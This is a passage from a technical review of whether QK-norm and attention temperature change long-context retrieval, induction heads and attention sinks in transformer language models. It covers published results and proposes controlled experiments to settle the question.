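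In *Scale-invariant attention*, Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025) applied the logarithmic rule to models with QK-norm. They trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 4K tokens and measured the loss at up to 64K. Their "LogN" models multiply the logits by $s \ln N$, where $N$ is the length of the text and $s$ is learned. They combined this scaling with ordinary RoPE and with p-RoPE, which leaves out the slowest rotations. They also tested ALiBi, which replaces the rotations with a penalty that grows with distance.

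For a retrieval test, they fine-tuned each model to find three needles in 4K-token texts and then tried it on longer ones. At 4K, every method in the table found about 96% of the needles.

| Method | Loss at 4K | Loss at 64K | Needles found at 16K | Needles found at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 3.261 | 5.260 | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE and LogN | 3.260 | 3.378 | 27.6% | 6.4% |
| p-RoPE | 3.260 | 5.735 | 25.0% | 0% |
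| p-RoPE and LogN | 3.256 | 3.317 | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| ALiBi | 3.281 | 3.270 | 2.0% | 0.3% |

With RoPE, LogN removes about 94% of the rise in loss between 4K and 64K tokens but makes almost no difference at 4K. The models' QK-norm appears to have no gain, which would limit the logits in the plain RoPE model to 11.3, yet a learned temperature lowered the loss at the training length by only 0.001. Limited sharpness therefore doesn't seem to hurt these models until the text gets longer.

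The loss at 64K is weak evidence about sharpness, because a model can predict most words in a long document without using its distant parts. ALiBi, for example, keeps the loss just as low by favouring nearby text, but it finds almost none of the needles.

In the needle tests, LogN and p-RoPE each help little alone, but a model with both finds 94% of the needles in texts 16 times as long as those in training. QK-norm therefore doesn't prevent a small model from retrieving information over long distances. Temperature was only part of the problem, because sharper attention helped little until the slow rotations were removed.

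This still doesn't show that LogN repairs damage done by QK-norm. All the models in the experiment had QK-norm, and models without it might have failed at 64K in the same way and recovered just as well. Anson and colleagues also used LogN during training, so the networks could adapt to it. Changing the temperature of a model after training would be a stricter test.

*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compares a constant temperature with one that depends on position. Its model, HypeNet, combines softmax attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. It was converted from Qwen 3, which has QK-norm. Multiplying all the logits by 1.5 improved retrieval in long texts, and a multiplier that grew with the logarithm of the token's position improved it further. But the conversion changed much else, so the improvement can't be attributed to undoing an effect of QK-norm.

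Bertsch and colleagues found a smaller gap between the Llama and Olmo designs with YaRN, a context-extension method that also rescales the logits. This is consistent with temperature explaining some of the difference, but the evidence is weak because the designs differ in more than QK-norm.

A preset temperature can also succeed where QK-norm fails. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) compares the two in networks without residual connections, which normally carry a token's information past the attention layer unchanged. The training loss got stuck near 7.4 within a few hundred steps with QK-norm, but fell to about 2.67 with a preset temperature that varied by layer. This is weak evidence about ordinary language models because these networks are so unusual.

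Apparently nobody has published the most direct test, which is to take a matched pair of trained models and rescale the logits of the one with QK-norm. *SharpDraft* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, scales the queries so that the highest-ranked keys keep a chosen share of the attention as the text grows. Researchers could use this method to set that share in each layer of the QK-norm model to its partner's level, then repeat the needle test. If the model then found the needles as often as its partner, temperature would be enough to explain the difference. If it only attended more sharply to the wrong tokens, the difference would have to lie in how its heads rank tokens. The partner's temperature should be tuned too, since a better setting might help both models.

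The OlmPool models would be a good place to start testing the temperature explanation, because it may already fail there. The August revision by Bertsch and colleagues indicates that QK-norm lowers the entropy of individual heads in those models. If so, matching the entropy of the partner model without QK-norm would mean making attention flatter, which seems unlikely to help a head find a needle.

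## Do the same attention heads form?

Rescaling the logits of a trained model could show whether its heads attend to the right tokens too weakly. It could not show whether training with a stabiliser produces the same heads in the first place. For that, researchers would have to find the induction, previous-token, sink and retrieval heads in matched runs and test what each of them does. (A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one.)

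A limited search found no study that does this for QK-norm or soft-capping. OlmPool's retrieval scores come close, but they were too low in every model to be informative. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) counted sink heads with and without QK-norm, but its two models also differ in another normalisation layer. The other evidence is indirect, and comes from studies of how heads form in general and from QK-norm models without a matched model for comparison.

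### How to recognise an induction head

Suppose the tokens A B appear early in a text and A appears again later. To find B from the second A, an induction head needs help from an earlier layer, because B's own vector doesn't initially contain the information that A came before it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the process into five steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from B to the previous token, A.
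2. That head copies information about A into B's vector.
3. The induction head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the vectors.
4. Its query at the second A matches the key at B.
5. It copies B to the output.

QK-norm directly affects only the matching in steps 1 and 4, and a head can match queries to keys by direction alone. With a gain of one and 128-dimensional heads, a key whose cosine with the query is 0.6 gets 78% of the attention weight among 256 tokens if the other keys have cosines of zero. The formula therefore doesn't obviously prevent induction heads from forming, at least in short texts.

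*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) scores the two parts of induction separately. The prefix-matching score measures how much a head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the copying score measures whether the head promotes the token it attends to. Heads that score high on one usually score high on the other, but researchers need both. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that helped form them, got worse results with a score that covered only the attention pattern.

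These scores depend on how sharply a head attends, which is another problem when comparing QK-norm with standard attention. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) gives models 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens, each containing A B and ending in a second A. A head counts as an induction head if its attention on B is at least 50 times its attention on a typical other token. With 256 tokens, it must put about 16% of its attention on B to pass. A head that puts 20% on B has a ratio of 64 and passes. If a higher temperature lowers this to 10%, the ratio falls to 28 and the head fails, although B is still its top-ranked token. QK-norm could therefore appear to remove induction heads when it has only made them less sharp. Counting how often B has the highest logit would avoid this.

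*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) tests what the heads do by giving a model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. The model can't predict the random tokens the first time, so the gain measures copying from the context. Wang then replaces the outputs of selected heads with their average values and measures how much of the gain disappears.

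| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Share of the induction gain lost |
|---|---|
| The 5 induction heads | 60.8% |
| A group of 30 heads that includes those 5 | 94.7% |
| Random groups of 30 from the same layers (median) | 1.9% |

The remaining 25 heads in the group together matter a good deal, although freezing any one of them alone has almost no effect. Comparing only the highest-scoring heads in two models could therefore miss many of the heads that contribute to copying.

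Attention knockout is a narrower intervention that leaves the head in place but stops it from attending to particular tokens. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) blocks a head's attention to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one, and compares this with removing the whole head. If the two have about the same effect, the head probably works mainly through the induction pattern.

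### Induction heads in a model with QK-norm

Xu tracked how attention heads formed across the public checkpoints of three models with about 1 billion active parameters. He doesn't mention QK-norm, but OLMoE appears to be the only one that uses it. OLMoE's developers kept QK-norm even though it slowed training. The OLMo family adopted it only with OLMo 2, and Pythia has an older design without it.

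| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK-norm | No | No | Yes |
| Attention heads | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Tokens before 3 induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion or fewer |
| Tokens before 30 previous-token heads | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion or fewer |
| Tokens before half of the heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Sink heads at the end of training | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |
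| Overlap between first and final induction heads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction and previous-token heads may have formed earlier. All three types of head can evidently form in a model trained with QK-norm. This doesn't show whether QK-norm changes them, because no one has run the same tests on a version of OLMoE trained without it.

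The comparison between OLMoE and OLMo 1B is unreliable. OLMo's share of sink heads jumped from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, while OLMoE's share rose gradually and ended slightly lower. Xu attributes both differences to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, but QK-norm could equally be responsible. The comparison also includes only one training run per model.

OLMoE's many sink heads are consistent with the very weak sink in Cohere's QK-norm model. A head can count as a sink if it gives the first token 30 times as much attention as a typical other token. In a 256-token text, that is about 11% of the head's attention. Cohere measured total attention in texts of at least 8,000 tokens, where the same ratio would give the first token less than 0.4%.

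The set of induction heads changed considerably as training continued. The overlap in the table is the number of heads in both the first and final sets divided by the number in either, so two shared heads out of seven would give 0.29. In OLMoE, the two most selective heads at the first checkpoint had ratios of 165 and 156. By the end of training, these had fallen to 3 and 1, while another head had risen from 25 to 165. In OLMo, new heads joined the set and none dropped out. No sink head stopped being a sink in any model.

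A head that no longer has the induction pattern may still help with induction. Removing the OLMoE head whose ratio fell from 156 to 1 still lowered accuracy on the copying test by 3.1 percentage points. That head had begun to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, which other heads could use to find what came next. Another OLMoE head attended this way throughout training and never had the induction pattern, but removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. These effects are large for a test on which the models' final accuracy was only 4–5%, but such low accuracy makes the measurements noisy. In Pythia, by contrast, the heads that lost the pattern became attention sinks, and removing them no longer lowered accuracy.

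Two matched models could therefore have different induction heads at the same checkpoint only because one has developed faster. We can't distinguish this from a lasting effect of QK-norm by comparing the models at a single checkpoint.

### Does the first token attract attention by direction or by length?

QK-norm removes differences in key length, so it would weaken sinks directly if the first token attracted attention with an unusually long key. But in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is much shorter than average, and that its cosine with the queries of other tokens is large enough to outweigh the short length. *SinkRouter* (2026) also measured short first-token keys and likewise concluded that direction is probably the main cause of sinks.

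This is a clear exception to Tao and colleagues' description of key length as how strongly other queries attend to a token. It also means QK-norm would lengthen the sink's key relative to the others. Whether this strengthens the sink depends on the directions of the other keys. In the next table, the first key has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with the query, while the other keys have length 15. The query has length 22.6, the head dimension is 128, and the gain is one.

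| Cosine of the other keys | Sink's lead in logits, standard | Sink's lead, headwise QK-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 12.0 | 9.1 |

If the other keys have small positive cosines with the query, normalisation shrinks their logits and the sink gets further ahead. If their cosines are negative, their greater length had been pushing their logits down, and normalisation weakens that effect. The loss of key length alone therefore doesn't predict weaker sinks.

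### Sinks without massive activations

Sun and colleagues explain how the first token gets its distinctive key. In most large language models, one or two early feed-forward layers add extremely large values, called massive activations, to a few channels of the first token's vector. When the attention layer that follows these feed-forward layers applies RMSNorm to its input, the massive activations dominate the root mean square. Dividing by it leaves the other channels close to zero, so the normalised vector is nearly the same whatever the first token is. The key matrix turns this vector into a nearly constant key, and many heads learn queries that point towards it. The massive activations stay in the running sum until late layers cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, they first appear in the second layer, which may help to explain why Xu never found a sink head in the first two layers of any model.

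This process creates the sink mainly through direction, so it could still work with QK-norm. Sun and colleagues report massive activations and sinks in Qwen3 8B and 14B, which use headwise QK-norm. In both models, 99.93% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce massive activations when placed at the start of a text.

They also trained models with Llama's 7-billion-parameter design and different normalisation. They give the training length as 100 billion tokens, but the listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, would give 10 billion. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which one token in the first half of a 64-token text gets more than 30% of the attention on average.

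| What the model normalises | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer inputs | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sublayer inputs and outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Queries, keys and sublayer outputs | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Nothing, with a tanh-based function instead | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The last model squashes each entry separately, so it can't turn a vector with a few huge values into a nearly constant one. It still has the most sink heads, which shows that massive activations aren't the only way to make a sink. Normalising the sublayer outputs also removes most of the massive activations but leaves the sinks.

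The third model provides the closest published evidence on whether QK-norm changes the number of sink heads. Its sink ratio is 2.7 points below the second model's, or about 28 of 1,024 heads. But the third model also lacks the usual normalisation of sublayer inputs, and each model was trained only once, so QK-norm may not be the cause. The same applies to the drop in the largest activation from 520 to 92, which QK-norm alone is unlikely to explain because Qwen 3 uses QK-norm and still has massive activations.

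The learning rate affected the sink ratio much more than this change of normalisation did. With normalised inputs, the sink ratio ranged from 18.6% to 51.5% across five learning rates. Lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00015 reduced the ratio from 46.0% to 31.8%. Gu and colleagues likewise found weaker sinks at low learning rates in much smaller models, even when they trained those models for more steps. If researchers train a QK-norm model at a higher learning rate because it can tolerate one, the higher rate itself could change the model's sinks.

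### Should QK-norm weaken sinks?

The best reason to expect weaker sinks is the limit on the gap between logits, which matters more as texts get longer. If the other tokens have equal logits, one token needs a logit $\ln(9(n-1))$ higher than theirs to hold 90% of the attention among $n$ tokens. Under headwise QK-norm with a gain of one, its cosine with the query must therefore exceed theirs by $\ln(9(n-1))/11.3$.

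| Text length | Gap in logits for 90% | Difference in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.3 | 0.56 |
| 8,000 | 11.2 | 0.99 |
| 128,000 | 14.0 | 1.23 |

With 64 tokens, a cosine of 0.6 for the sink and about 0 for the other keys is enough. With 128,000 tokens, the other keys would have to point well away from the query, for example at a cosine of −0.6. A larger gain would reduce the difference in cosine needed, but it would also sharpen the head's attention when it is not using the sink.

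This fits the otherwise conflicting measurements fairly well. Sun and colleagues used 64-token texts and found only slightly fewer sink heads with QK-norm. Tao and colleagues measured up to 512 tokens and found slightly more attention on the first token in the longer texts. Cohere measured at least 8,000 tokens and found the sink had almost vanished. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Ai2 also found weaker sinks with layerwise QK-norm, which allows much larger gaps in individual heads.

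Training time is another possible reason. In Xu's OLMo 1B, most sink heads formed between 117 and 264 billion tokens. OlmPool's models stopped ordinary pretraining at 140 billion, so QK-norm might have delayed their sinks rather than weakened them permanently. Cohere's models trained on 750 billion tokens, so a delay is less likely there.

Released models offer only weak evidence. *ValueDiff* (2026) compared the direction of the first token's key with the average direction of the other keys in 11 models. In Llama, the two directions are clearly opposed throughout the network, while in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, whose attention sinks are suppressed, they aren't. Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 lie in between. Gemma 2 has soft-capping but no QK-norm, so QK-norm can't be the only reason for the intermediate pattern.

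Weakening the sink may not remove anything useful from the model. Gu and colleagues gave each head of a small model an extra learned key whose value was always zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the loss barely changed (3.72, against 3.73 without the key). This supports Bertsch and colleagues' suggestion that sinks absorb unneeded attention. When Sun and colleagues let models scale each head's output according to the current token, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 6.4% and perplexity stayed the same.

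A QK-norm head might also produce a small output by spreading its attention over many tokens whose values partly cancel. It would then serve the same function as a sink head through a different mechanism. In Cohere's model, most of the sink's attention moved to irrelevant parts of the document, which would fit this explanation, but confirming it would require measuring the heads' outputs.

### How much do heads vary between random starts?

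Two runs of the same architecture can develop their heads at very different times. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts per size. In one task, a model reads a sequence that begins with 1 and ends with 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and must predict 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did, but at different points in training.

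To check whether attention was responsible, they compared the first checkpoint that solved the task with the one just before it. They reran the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's attention weights at a time with the same head's attention weights from the later checkpoint. They then replaced the attention weights of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once, which recovered most of the improvement. Those 16 included previous-token heads and heads that attend to the token to be copied, and the repetition task needed both.

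This variation makes a single pair of runs hard to interpret. Suppose a small model has a 70% chance of learning a task with or without QK-norm. If researchers train one model of each kind, there is a 42% chance that only one will learn it. At larger sizes, where every run succeeds, they may instead mistake a difference in timing for an effect of QK-norm.

Average entropy can mislead for the same reason. Baherwani and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task with a known correct attention pattern. During one sudden drop in the loss, two heads went from nearly uniform attention to the correct pattern, and their entropy fell sharply. If a QK-norm model has higher average entropy than its partner, the reason may be that some of its heads have not formed yet.

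QK-norm can affect whether heads form by changing how the model trains, rather than what it can represent. *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (2026) describes an extreme case in an unusual architecture that computes with complex numbers. Without normalisation, each query's logits at the start of training were equal to within about 0.0001, so the gradient did almost nothing to favour one token over another. After 30,000 steps, attention was still uniform in every layer, while the models with normalised queries and keys trained successfully. Ordinary transformers learn selective heads without QK-norm, but adding it could still change how soon they do.

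### What experiment would settle the matter?

A decisive experiment would train models with standard attention, QK-norm and soft-capping, each from several random starts. Five runs per design could detect only a very large effect. If all five QK-norm runs formed a given type of head and only one of the five standard runs did, a Fisher exact test would give a p-value of about 0.048. The models could be fairly small, since all ten of the 160-million-parameter Pythia models learned the repetition task.

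All the designs should train stably at the same learning rate, but a rate tuned for QK-norm may be too high without it. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), the only divergence came from removing QK-norm at the tuned rate. Researchers could choose a lower rate that suits every design, but low rates also weaken sinks. They should therefore repeat the comparison with each design at its own best rate and check whether the result stays the same.

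They would then have to match heads by function instead of by position. For every head, they could record how often the correct token has the highest logit on induction, previous-token and retrieval tests, and how much attention goes to the first token. They could then compare how many heads of each type form and in which layers. Repeating the comparison at several checkpoints would show whether a difference is permanent or the heads only form later in one model.

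Ablations would show whether heads with the same pattern also have the same effect. Researchers could remove more and more of the top-ranked induction heads and plot how much of Wang's induction gain remains, with random heads from the same layers as a control. The whole curve matters more than the effect of any single head, because heads can compensate for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that some heads in Pythia 160M became better at induction as others became worse.

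The experiment also needs a control for entropy. The simplest is to rescale the logits of the trained QK-norm models, as in the test of the temperature explanation, but with entropies matched between heads that have the same function. If the differences in ablation effects disappear, sharpness is enough to explain them. Any differences that remain are harder to interpret, because the later layers were not trained with the sharper attention and may work poorly with it.

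A stronger control would be to train additional models with standard attention and an adjustable temperature that keeps each layer's entropy close to that of the QK-norm runs. These models could still use key length to rank tokens. If they formed the same heads as the QK-norm models, the change in entropy would be enough to produce the result. If they formed the same heads as standard models without the temperature adjustment, QK-norm must affect head formation in some other way. Either conclusion would require a larger difference between designs than between random starts of the same design.

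Researchers could already do part of this with OlmPool, without training new models. Its public checkpoints include two pairs of models that differ only in layerwise QK-norm, as far as the developers could arrange. Researchers could score and ablate the heads in both pairs, and rescale their attention logits to match entropies. Xu's models formed their first three induction heads within 23 billion tokens. OlmPool's models trained for much longer, so induction heads should be easier to study in them than retrieval heads were. To find out when the induction heads form, researchers would need checkpoints from early in training.

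OlmPool has four pairs of models that differ only in their initial weights, which would give a rough idea of how much heads vary by chance. But it doesn't have several random starts for each side of the QK-norm comparison. All its models also share one learning-rate schedule, so the pool can't show whether an effect of QK-norm appears only with that schedule. An entropy control during training would require new runs, as would any test of soft-capping.
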